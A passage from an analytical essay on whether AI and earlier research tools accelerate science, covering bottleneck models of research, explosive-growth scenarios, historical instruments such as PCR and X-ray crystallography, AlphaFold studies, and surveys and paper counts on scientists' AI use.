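All these figures depend on θ. The best direct estimate comes from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019), which studied how the impact of a team's papers and patents depends on its members. A team's impact typically lies near the harmonic average of its members' records, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019). If a strong researcher could make up for a weak one, the team's impact should lie near the ordinary average. For two colleagues with individual citation scores of 10 and 90, the harmonic average is 18 and the ordinary average is 50. Jones reports that θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied and about −1 in the median field.

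This is good evidence that the weakest part of a team strongly affects the result, but the study compared people, not machines. A colleague with a poor record may weaken a paper in ways that a slow centrifuge doesn't, for example by talking the team out of an ambitious idea. According to the abstract, people also tend to team up with others of similar impact, so very uneven teams are rare, and those that exist may be unusual in other ways. The differences between colleagues are also tiny compared with the improvement in computers, so an estimate based on people who differ by a factor of ten may not hold for a tool that improves by a factor of a million.

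Jones suggests a more direct test, which is to choose a research outcome, list the tasks it requires, give people or AI systems more help with some tasks than with others, and measure how much the outcome improves. Until someone does this for many kinds of research, the case for strong bottlenecks among machines depends largely on historical evidence.

### What history can reveal about θ

Jones proposes a way to judge θ from the past. If an important research task becomes vastly easier and progress doesn't explode, θ must be low, probably close to −1. His examples are regression in economics, telescopes and microscopes, which let people see things no eye could, and AlphaFold, which has not greatly sped up drug design.

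The inference from steady growth to strong bottlenecks works only if nothing else was slowing progress over the same period. Charles Jones has given two explanations for why income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, despite electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, he said one explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find, so the economy needs one big new technology after another just to keep growing at 2%. In a 2026 essay, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he notes that many of these inventions automated some of the tasks involved in creating ideas, and he attributes their modest effect to weak links, his term for bottlenecks. Both explanations can be true, but the more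 we attribute the steady growth rate to ideas getting harder to find, the less evidence it provides for strong bottlenecks.

As a rough estimate, suppose calculation took 5% of research spending in the early 1970s, which is a guess, and then became 100 million times cheaper over 50 years. Benjamin Jones's model gives the resulting gain in research output for any θ. Measured research productivity fell by about 5.1% a year. The last column is the sum of that decline and the yearly gain, which is how fast difficulty must have risen.

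| θ | Gain in research output over 50 years | Gain per year | Rise in difficulty per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1-fold | 0.2% | 5.3% |
| −0.5 | 1.2-fold | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| 0 | 2.5-fold | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 14,000-fold | 19% | 24% |

The last row is not believable, because a gain of 19% a year would have shown up as a huge acceleration in growth. So θ cannot have been well above zero. The other rows are much harder to tell apart. Even with θ at zero, cheap calculation would have added less than half a percentage point to yearly growth if β is about 4, and worse management of science, or something else that slowed it, could have hidden that.

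For forecasts about AI, though, the difference between those rows is very large. If AI made a third of research a million times cheaper, research would speed up about 2.2-fold with θ at −1, 3.3-fold with θ at −0.5 and 100-fold with θ at zero. The record of computers fits all three values, because calculation was probably too small a part of research for even a very large improvement to reveal much about θ. A field that once spent most of its money on calculation would be a better test. The history of computing can't show by itself that θ is close to −1, but it is consistent with the estimate from teams, which makes that estimate somewhat more credible.

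### Weak links in the whole economy

Faster research in some fields would speed up the whole economy by less. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back the economy. If research in half the economy went ten times faster and the other half stayed the same, the overall speed-up would be about 1.8 times, using a harmonic average.

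Charles Jones (2026) bases his forecast in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* on this kind of reasoning. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate and what hypothesis to test. He thinks AI may well accelerate growth, but that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

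Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how strong these bottlenecks are. They assume a θ of about −2.3 for the whole economy, which means stronger bottlenecks than Benjamin Jones assumes for research. They rely partly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which imply a θ between about −2.3 and −0.4. They also look at what US businesses pay for computing. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it. Computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%, although computers are everywhere.

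They then ask where past growth came from. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. This supports Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the range of tasks machines do matters most. The weak point is that they measured this range by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the lower bound on how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

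Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in research and ordinary production. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise be. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and becomes explosive around 2060. In the slower scenario, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people always keep 3% of them. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, but falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, if they don't.

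*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to how seriously each group takes weak links. But people who use the same models also disagree. Bayesian Investor notes that the fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, and expects at least 30% by then because of earlier automation.

### Redesigning the work around the cheap step

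Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of steps, but researchers can change the list. Suppose engineers spend 5% of a project on calculation and 95% on building and testing prototypes. Instant calculation would make the project only 1.05 times as fast. If the engineers then learn to test half of their designs in simulation, using the same computer, building and testing prototypes falls to 47.5% of the original project time, and the project becomes 2.1 times as fast as it was originally.

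In Jones and Tonetti's model, the procedure for a task can change while the task itself remains. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, but they first did it by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. A new procedure that lets a machine do a task more cheaply has the same effect in the model as a better machine, so it can turn a human task into a machine task, but the other tasks still have to be done.

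Redesign can also go wrong, as it may have when drug companies adopted mass screening. It helps only if the faster step is a good enough substitute for the slow one. If a simulation models the physics incorrectly, engineers will have to go back to testing prototypes.

Redesign takes time, as it did when factories switched to electric motors, so bottlenecks may be weaker over decades than over a few years. Ahmadpoor and Jones based their estimate on completed papers and patents, so it describes how a team's work fits together at one time and can't capture the effects of redesign. Jones and Tonetti similarly argue that, across the whole economy, capital and labour can replace each other more easily once firms can change which tasks machines do, even if the tasks remain just as hard to replace with one another.

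If that is right, θ could be −1 or lower for the next few years of AI and closer to zero later. Anyone who believes this has to explain why 70 years with computers were not long enough for θ to rise. Perhaps computers were never a good enough substitute for the slow steps, but AI that can plan experiments and run robots might be. The share of their income that US businesses pay for computing has fallen, even though they had 25 years to find more uses for computers as prices fell. This is evidence against a large long-run rise in θ.

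### When automation spreads quickly

A negative θ limits what any fixed list of machine tasks can achieve, but it doesn't limit growth in the same way if the list keeps getting longer. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where growth rises without limit. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result in the model if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

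With θ at −1, research becomes up to four times as productive each time the share of tasks left to people halves. If the share halved every five years, productivity would rise by as much as 32% a year. For a while, that would be far faster than research has been getting harder, which is 5% or more a year. Bottlenecks would still limit research as strongly as before, but each would last only a few years.

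Davidson and his co-authors disagree with Charles Jones more about how fast automation will happen than about the mathematics. Both models allow explosive growth, but only if machines take over new tasks quickly. Jones and Tonetti base their pace of automation on the past record of either the whole economy or the computer industry. Davidson and his co-authors start from recent progress in AI and assume that AI will do all of software research. The history of computers and the internet can't show which starting point is better, because those tools never took over research tasks nearly as fast as Davidson and his co-authors assume AI will.

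Work that has to happen in order could also limit the gains from rapid automation. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra researchers can't shorten the sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this seldom mattered much in the past because the number of researchers grew slowly, and people found ways to divide up the work about as fast as new researchers arrived. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold in a few years, there might not be enough time to work out how to divide the work among them. Benjamin Jones's figures may be too high because his model leaves out this limit and assumes that a laboratory with twice the money can always do each task twice as fast.

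## Instruments and communication advances that did speed up discovery

If research is limited by its slowest step, a tool that removes that step should speed it up a great deal. This has happened, and such cases are the best evidence against the claim that better tools don't accelerate science. The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as acceleration. Tools commonly cause a burst of discoveries in one field that later dies down. They more rarely raise a field's pace for good, so that progress is still faster decades later. It is hard to name any single tool that made all of science faster for long.

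### What new instruments revealed

Moons are easy to count, which makes jumps in their discovery easy to see. Before 1610 people knew of one moon, the Earth's. In January of that year Galileo pointed a telescope at Jupiter and found four more within a week. Nobody found another for 45 years. Between 1655 and 1684 Christiaan Huygens and Giovanni Cassini found five around Saturn with better telescopes. A century later William Herschel, who built much larger ones, found four more between 1787 and 1789. After each improvement, astronomers quickly found moons that had been just out of sight, then had to wait for the next improvement to find more.

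The microscope's benefits came more slowly. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in 1676, but Robert Koch didn't show that a bacterium causes anthrax until 1876. In between, people could see microbes but had no good way to find out what they did. Koch needed methods for growing the bacteria outside the body and infecting animals with them, as well as better lenses than Leeuwenhoek's.

X-ray crystallography led to discoveries much faster. In 1912 Max von Laue found that a crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Within about a year, William and Lawrence Bragg had used such patterns to work out the positions of the atoms in table salt, which nobody could have observed before.

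The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which Kary Mullis developed in the 1980s, let biologists copy DNA in hours instead of days. Before PCR, they often had too little DNA to study and had to grow more of it inside bacteria. PCR doubles the DNA in a test tube with each cycle of heating and cooling, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion (2³⁰). Doctors could then detect a virus in a drop of blood, and biologists could identify species from traces of DNA in fossils.

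### How many discoveries depended on a new tool

In *Discovery tools*, Krauss (2026) examined all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel prize in science between 1901 and 2022, and classed 149 (28%) as new methods or instruments. The ten most useful tools, which include PCR, X-ray diffraction and the electron microscope, each led to at least four later prizewinning discoveries. Most were cheap to invent. For example, Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929.

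*Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 major discoveries, argues that even discoveries that seem accidental usually come soon after someone first uses a powerful new tool. One of its examples is the first planet found outside the solar system, which astronomers detected with a new spectrograph. *Redefining the scientific method* goes further and argues that discovery today requires sophisticated methods or instruments. It found that scientists had used at least one such method or instrument in every major discovery, and statistics in 62% of them.

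These counts include only successes. To know whether statistics helps people make discoveries, we would also need to know what share of unimportant papers use it. If that share is also 62%, the figure is not evidence that statistics helps. Nobody has counted the new instruments that led to no discoveries, either. Even when a tool is necessary, improving it may not speed up discovery. Every modern astronomer needs electricity, for example, but a better power supply would not lead to more discoveries.

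Timing is better evidence that new instruments sped up discovery. *Big and Small* (2010) reports that the astronomer Martin Harwit found that discoveries in astronomy usually came within five years of the technology that made them possible. We would expect this if astronomers had been waiting for the technology. The pattern would be weaker evidence if useful new instruments arrived every few years anyway, because almost any discovery would then come soon after one.

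Harwit also tried to estimate how much was left to find. If astronomers keep rediscovering the same phenomena with very different instruments, probably few others remain. *The Exploration of the Unknown* reports that, by this reasoning, astronomers had already seen perhaps 30–40% of the major phenomena they will ever detect. Both findings suggest that an instrument produces a jump in discovery rather than a lasting rise. *Big and Small* likewise argues that refining an existing technology brings diminishing returns, so a field needs a steady supply of new technologies to keep growing exponentially.

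### The invention of a method of invention

Some tools can produce many inventions. The economist Zvi Griliches described such a case in 1957. Corn breeders had learned to inbreed separate lines of corn for several generations and then cross them, which gave vigorous, uniform plants. A hybrid that grew well in Iowa did poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the procedure with lines suited to each region. Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing because breeders could keep using the procedure to produce new kinds of corn.

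Corn yields are one of the clearest examples of a lasting increase in the pace of progress. US farmers harvested about 25 bushels an acre in the 1860s and still did in the early 1930s. Yields then began to climb as hybrids spread, and have since risen by between one and two bushels an acre a year. Fertiliser, pesticides and machinery also contributed, and some hybrids were bred to make use of them.

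Growth in corn yields did not keep accelerating, and research effort on corn had to rise steeply to maintain the pace. A method of invention can thus speed up progress for generations while research productivity falls.

Some economists hope AI will be a method of invention for many fields at once. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) says this would speed up productivity growth for a long time. A method of inventing tools would keep improving research year after year, rather than just once as an ordinary tool does.

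Computers may already have been such a method. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, used a machine-learning classifier to sort more than 3 million papers. The share that mainly contributed a new method doubled from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. Among the most cited 1% of papers, that share rose by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. They attribute the change largely to cheap personal computers, statistical software and digital instruments.

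Scientists published far more new methods from the 1990s onwards, yet no measure of progress shows a matching acceleration. This counts against the idea that more tools mean faster progress. Perhaps most of these methods were small improvements to steps that were not slowing research down. Methods papers were about as common among the least cited papers as among the most cited, so the typical methods paper was no more influential than other research.

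### Letters, libraries and cheap flights

Economists have measured the effects of better communication more carefully than those of instruments. Before 1840, the price of sending a letter in Britain depended on distance, and a letter from London to Edinburgh cost more than twelve pence. The Uniform Penny Post then cut the price to a penny for any distance, so postage fell most between distant places. In *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues (2022) used these differences to study patents, as well as citations in the *Philosophical Transactions*, a leading scientific journal. They found that cheaper letters increased the exchange of scientific knowledge and the development of new technology.

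Four other studies made similar comparisons. Jeremiah Dittmar studied the printing press, and Enrico Berkes and Peter Nencka studied the public libraries that Andrew Carnegie paid for. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied public collections of cells and microbes, which send samples to any laboratory that asks. Christian Catalini and colleagues studied new routes that a low-cost airline opened between US cities.

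| New means of access | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Printing press | European cities that had a press by 1500, and similar ones that did not | population grew 21 percentage points more from 1500 to 1600, when the average city grew by 30% |
| Carnegie libraries | US cities that built one, and cities that qualified for the money but turned it down | roughly a tenth more patents over 20 years |
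| Biological collections | papers whose materials moved to a public collection for unrelated reasons, and similar papers | citations rose by more than half |
| Low-cost flights | pairs of scientists before and after the airline connected their cities | 30–110% more collaborations |

These effects are real but mostly local, and none of the outcomes measured was discovery itself. Dittmar measured city populations, which can grow because a press attracts merchants and bookbinders. Before that study, economists had found no effect of printing in national productivity figures, much as they later struggled to find an effect of computers. The extra collaborations between cities may have replaced others, as may have happened with BITNET.

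The biological collections probably come closest to removing a bottleneck. A researcher can't recreate an unusual cell line from a published description, so follow-up work can't begin unless the original laboratory or a collection supplies it. Libraries and cheap postage, by contrast, usually save people time on something they could have done anyway.

### What happened when scientists lost access

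The First World War provides the reverse experiment, in which communication between scientists got worse. The Allies and the Central Powers no longer exchanged journals promptly or attended each other's conferences, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted scientists from the Central Powers. Germany had won more than 40% of the Nobel prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, so this cut many scientists off from the best work in their field.

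Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%. Scientists kept citing the enemy's pre-war papers as before, so the drop probably happened because they didn't know about the newer papers, not because they refused to cite the enemy.

To measure the effect, the economists compared fields that had relied on research from the other camp with fields that had relied on research at home. American biochemists had relied on the other camp's research, while American biologists had relied more on work from the United States. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had relied on foreign work also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.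 The results held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons, and when they accounted for disruption that affected a whole country or field.

A loss of 30% is much larger than the 6–17% that some groups of life scientists gained from BITNET. The two results are consistent if access has diminishing returns, so that hearing nothing of the best foreign work hurts scientists much more than getting journals sooner helps those who already receive them.

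The war also hurt productive scientists most. Those with above-average output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. BITNET did little for output at the top universities, because leading scientists in the 1980s already had good libraries and travelled to conferences, so email gave them little that was new. Losing access to the most important 1% of papers did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%. A tool that finds the few papers that matter may therefore help researchers more than one that gives them many more papers. Iaria and colleagues think the main difficulty in accessing research today is recognising the best work among millions of papers.

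### AlphaFold as a measured instrument

AlphaFold2 gives economists an unusually good chance to see how a new instrument affects several stages of research. Finding a protein's shape by experiment takes months or years and costs around $100,000. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes for free. The predictions were often nearly as accurate as experimental results. If finding shapes had been holding biology back, research should have sped up soon afterwards.

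Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that structural biologists continued to solve about as many protein shapes by experiment as they had before AlphaFold. One reason is that AlphaFold's predictions can't fully replace experiments. About 10% of the amino acids it places with very high confidence are in the wrong position, and it usually predicts a protein's default shape rather than the shape the protein takes when a drug binds to it.

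Structural biologists did use the predictions in their experiments. To reconstruct a protein from its X-ray pattern, they usually start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they often couldn't do this for a protein with no close relative in the archive. By the end of the period studied, when researchers solved the structure of such a protein from a starting shape, that shape was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

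Yet easier reconstruction did not clearly raise the number of structures solved. Researchers must first complete many other steps, such as producing the protein in another organism, purifying it and growing a crystal. In a large US programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, work on fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins ended in a solved structure (Mohnen and Gans, 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*). Most of the failures were unrelated to reconstruction.

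People who use AlphaFold appear more productive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers who built on it submitted 45–49% more experimental structures but published only 2.5% more papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson warn that better researchers may have adopted it sooner, and Hill and Stein describe work by Yu that found that they did.

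Even if AlphaFold caused the whole 47% difference in output, it would have raised the field's total by only about 7%. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers that cite AlphaFold. Without the 47% increase, those researchers would have produced about 14 of every 100 structures deposited that year instead of 20.5, and the total would have been about 93.5 instead of 100. Hill and Stein's counts might not show a difference that small.

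### More research or different research

Mohnen and Gans report a much larger effect. They compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, and found that experiments on fully covered proteins rose by 41%. The total number of experiments could still have stayed flat. If laboratories had solved 100 structures in each group, then moved 17 experiments from the badly predicted proteins to the well-predicted ones, the groups would have 117 and 83 structures, a gap of 41%, and the total would still be 200.

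Findings differ on whether researchers are moving towards familiar or unfamiliar proteins. Mohnen and Gans found 64% more follow-up work on proteins whose structures had already been solved, and no increase in first structures. They worry that future AI systems will have less varied data to learn from. Sun and colleagues found that the share of work on novel proteins, which had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. Qian, whose study Hill and Stein summarise, found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well. The studies define novelty differently and make different comparisons. Sun and colleagues, for example, compare the whole field with its earlier trend, so they could find an improvement even if first structures never increased.

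Biologists who use protein shapes seem to have gained more from AlphaFold than those who produce them. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no experimental structure before July 2021 with those that did, for which AlphaFold's predictions added little. Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the others, and by 35–40% by 2024. Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight* describes a laboratory that had identified a key protein in zebrafish reproduction but lacked the skills to determine its shape. Without AlphaFold, the researchers would have had to wait for someone else to do it.

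This comparison doesn't show whether scientists did more research or just switched proteins. Hill and Stein's figures imply that before AlphaFold the two groups of proteins attracted very roughly equal numbers of papers. A 20% relative rise would therefore mean about 10% more papers in total if it came entirely from new work on unsolved proteins, but no increase if scientists only switched. Either way, AlphaFold let them choose what to study with less regard to which shapes someone had already solved.

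AlphaFold has also changed who does the research. In *Responding to Advances in AI*, Cavalli studied laboratories that had competed with the first AlphaFold in 2018. Those led by specialists grew and hired computer scientists, while those led by generalists shrank. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found in *AI-qualizing Science* that AlphaFold helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish in top journals, much as BITNET had.

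### Why drug development did not follow

Hill and Stein found no sign in data through 2024 that AlphaFold had sped up early drug discovery. Many people had expected it to, because most drugs work by binding to a protein. Approved drugs would take too long to appear, so they looked at laboratory tests that show whether a molecule binds to a given protein. Published tests on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted did not increase relative to tests on other proteins. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, but nothing suggests a large increase.

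Hill and Stein think the more likely explanation is that companies don't know enough about what the proteins whose shapes were newly predicted do. Before testing molecules against a protein, a company wants evidence that changing its activity would help patients, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Basic research on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease has risen, so drug research may follow later. Another possible explanation, that researchers had already solved the shapes of all the useful targets, seems unlikely because a US government programme estimated that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

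Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical research. But for researchers who used AlphaFold, their work as a whole did not get more clinical citations. Perhaps they used it on the projects that were already closest to medicine.

### What successful tools had in common

X-ray diffraction let scientists observe something they could not have observed before, however hard they tried. PCR removed a step that delayed many biologists, as AlphaFold did for the zebrafish researchers. Faster arithmetic did neither for most economists, nor did testing more compounds for most drug companies. This would explain how a $25 tool could start a new field while a millionfold improvement elsewhere changed little.

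The explanation is easy to abuse, because anyone can wait to see whether a tool succeeded before deciding whether it removed the limiting step. For the explanation to be useful, one has to identify that step in advance. One sign is what researchers are waiting for. Some biologists had identified a protein but couldn't continue without knowing its shape, so their limiting step was obvious, and AlphaFold helped them. Drug companies already knew the shapes of more proteins than they understood well, so one could have predicted that more shapes would help them less.

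Even the right tool speeds up research only until another step becomes the slowest, which is probably why jumps are much more common than lasting rises. Hybrid breeding avoided this limit for decades because breeders produced each new variety by repeating the same procedure, and farmers could test it within a season or two.

### Whether any tool made all of science faster

The largest acceleration on record came after about 1700, when the world economy began to grow much faster. By Angus Maddison's estimates, world income per person grew by about 0.05% a year between 1500 and 1820 and by 1.3% a year between 1870 and 1913, about 26 times as fast. In the centuries before this acceleration, Europeans had acquired the printing press, the telescope, the microscope and the scientific journal. Mokyr and others think that better knowledge and ways of sharing it were among the main causes. If they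 are right, tools did help to permanently raise the pace of progress almost everywhere.

The delay makes it hard to credit any one of them. Printing was 250 years old in 1700, and many of the machines of the early Industrial Revolution owed little to formal science. The number of researchers also grew. The historian Derek de Solla Price estimated that it doubled about every 15 years, which would mean a 10,000-fold increase between 1700 and 1900. With that many more researchers, growth could have become 26 times faster without better tools, even if research had become several hundred times harder.

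But tools may partly explain why there were so many more researchers. Cheap books let people who would never have met a scientist learn science, and new machines made societies rich enough to pay for laboratories. The printing press may have mattered more for increasing the number of people who could do research than as a research tool. Computers arrived when rich countries already had universities and research budgets, and the number of trained people still grew only as fast as schools could educate them.

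## What AI has measurably done for science so far

In most of science, the evidence on AI up to late 2026 fits the pattern of computers and the internet, in which individual researchers save time and publish more while their fields advance at about the old pace. The exception is mathematics, where in 2026 AI settled several problems that people had worked on for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859.

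### Seven hours a week

Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 scientists what AI had done for their work. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. Nearly half used AI every day.

A scientist who works 40 hours a week and saves seven can do what used to take 47 hours, a gain of about 18%. That is close to the 17% that life scientists at middle-ranked universities gained from BITNET. A professor who teaches most of the week and has only 15 hours for research could do almost 50% more research by spending all seven saved hours on it.

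Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told *Scientific American* (Peter Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026). If checking takes a quarter of the seven hours saved, the gain drops from 18% to 13%. All these figures depend on scientists' own guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. The survey recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

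Slower steps soon limit what scientists gain from the time saved. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and used to come up with 12. If AI doubles that to 24, the laboratory still tests ten, and its backlog grows by 14 a year instead of two. It makes more discoveries only if AI also helps it choose better hypotheses to test.

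### What scientists use AI for

AI companies can observe how scientists use their products instead of relying on scientists' memories. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. In a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and the figure measures their expectations rather than any actual speedup.

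Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined 207,000 research sessions with its AI, Claude, and compared what scientists used Claude for with how they divide their research time. One of the report's lead authors is Benjamin Jones, who built the model of research bottlenecks discussed earlier. The table gives some of the results, as reported by 박정환 (2026) in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Claude Code is the version of Claude for programming.

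| Kind of work | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Gathering data | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, who said AI would matter most for coming up with ideas and gathering data. They use it least for those jobs, relative to the time the jobs take. Scientists use Claude mainly where it already works well. The fifth of tasks that suit AI best, such as plotting data and running statistical tests, had twice as large a share of Claude sessions as of research time, and four times as large a share of Claude Code sessions. Hardly anyone used either tool for the fifth that suit AI least, which includes purifying chemicals and doing field surveys.

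This looks much like the history of computers, which sped up calculation enormously whether or not slow calculation was holding a field back. There are some signs of change, though. In Claude Science, a newer product, 8% of sessions went to generating ideas, which is about the same as idea generation's share of research time. The average session did work that would have taken a person 10.3 hours, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a report in a Chinese technology outlet. Liao and colleagues found that scientists who are still looking for a direction often ask AI to propose one.

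### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Scientists who use AI do publish more papers, but some of them would have published more anyway. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI use in 2.1 million draft papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They had an AI model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT, noted which words it used more often than the originals did, and looked for the same pattern in later abstracts. After a scientist's first paper with signs of AI use, their output rose compared with that of similar scientists whose papers showed none. The rise was 36% on arXiv, the archive that physicists began using in 1991, 53% on a similar archive for biology, and 60% on one for social science. It was largest, up to 89%, among scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions, which makes sense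 if AI mainly saved people the effort of writing in English.

However, the method is biased. If AI leaves visible traces in one in five of its users' papers, the method has a 20% chance of detecting a user who posts one paper and a 59% chance of detecting one who posts four. It would therefore tend to date people's first use of AI to their busiest months, even if AI had no effect on their output. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they have not shown cause and effect.

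*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature*) found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. The study covered 41 million papers from 1980 to 2025, so most of the AI in them is older machine learning, not chatbots. Selection is an even bigger worry with this finding, because for most of that period using AI took programming skill and a lot of data, which successful laboratories are more likely to have. The advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but those scientists can still differ in ambition, funding or choice of topic, any of which could lead a scientist both to take up AI and to publish more.

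Scientists choose whether to use AI, whereas they did not choose when to get BITNET, so it is harder to separate the effect of AI from differences between the scientists who use it and those who don't. The cleanest solution is to give AI to some researchers at random. Anthropic has begun a study of social scientists that includes such an experiment, and the study's first survey covered 1,260 of them.

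Even if AI caused the whole threefold difference, it would barely have changed the total number of papers. Only 0.75% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined used AI. If none of those would have existed without AI, it directly added less than 1% to the total.

The extra papers may also be worth less. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference among papers without traces of AI, but a lower chance among papers with them. Editors can no longer rely on polished prose as a rough sign that the authors took care.

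The evidence on whether AI narrows science is mixed. Hao and colleagues found a narrower range of topics, apparently because AI draws researchers to subjects with plenty of data. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who began using chatbots cited more books, newer papers and less famous ones. Both can be true, since a scientist can read more widely while working on a more popular topic. Narayanan and Kapoor think Google Scholar steers everyone to the same well-known papers, but the citation finding is evidence against the fear that AI will do the same.

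### Paper counts before and after 2026

If AI had sped up research across whole fields, total output should have risen faster, regardless of who adopted it first. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined 20 years of arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers and found very little acceleration. The number of papers about AI itself had more than quadrupled in recent years, but the number of papers on other subjects grew only slightly faster than before. The average paper had no more theorems than before, and no clear increase in figures or tables.

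Established authors had their names on more papers, but mostly because teams had grown. If two people who write two papers each start adding each other as co-authors, each has four papers instead of two, though together they still produce four. When Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, output per author was roughly flat.

Brand also had AI check 4,800 mathematical proofs for mistakes. The error rate in 2025 was, if anything, higher than before, and some of the increase came from algebra mistakes. Simple mistakes like these should have become rarer if researchers had been running their proofs through AI before posting them. Brand suspects that adoption is slow and that researchers have no attention to spare for more results.

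Most of Brand's samples end in 2025, and paper counts have since jumped. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reports that arXiv received 230,322 papers from January to August 2026, 27% more than in the same months of 2025. Mathematics papers increased by 33.5%. The paper compares mathematics with a mix of other subjects, weighted so that its paper counts closely followed those of mathematics from 2018. The two stayed within about 2% of each other on a yearly basis up to 2025, but in 2026 mathematics was 11.9% ahead. This comparison can't prove that AI caused the gap, and it can't show AI's full effect because AI was probably adding papers in the other subjects too.

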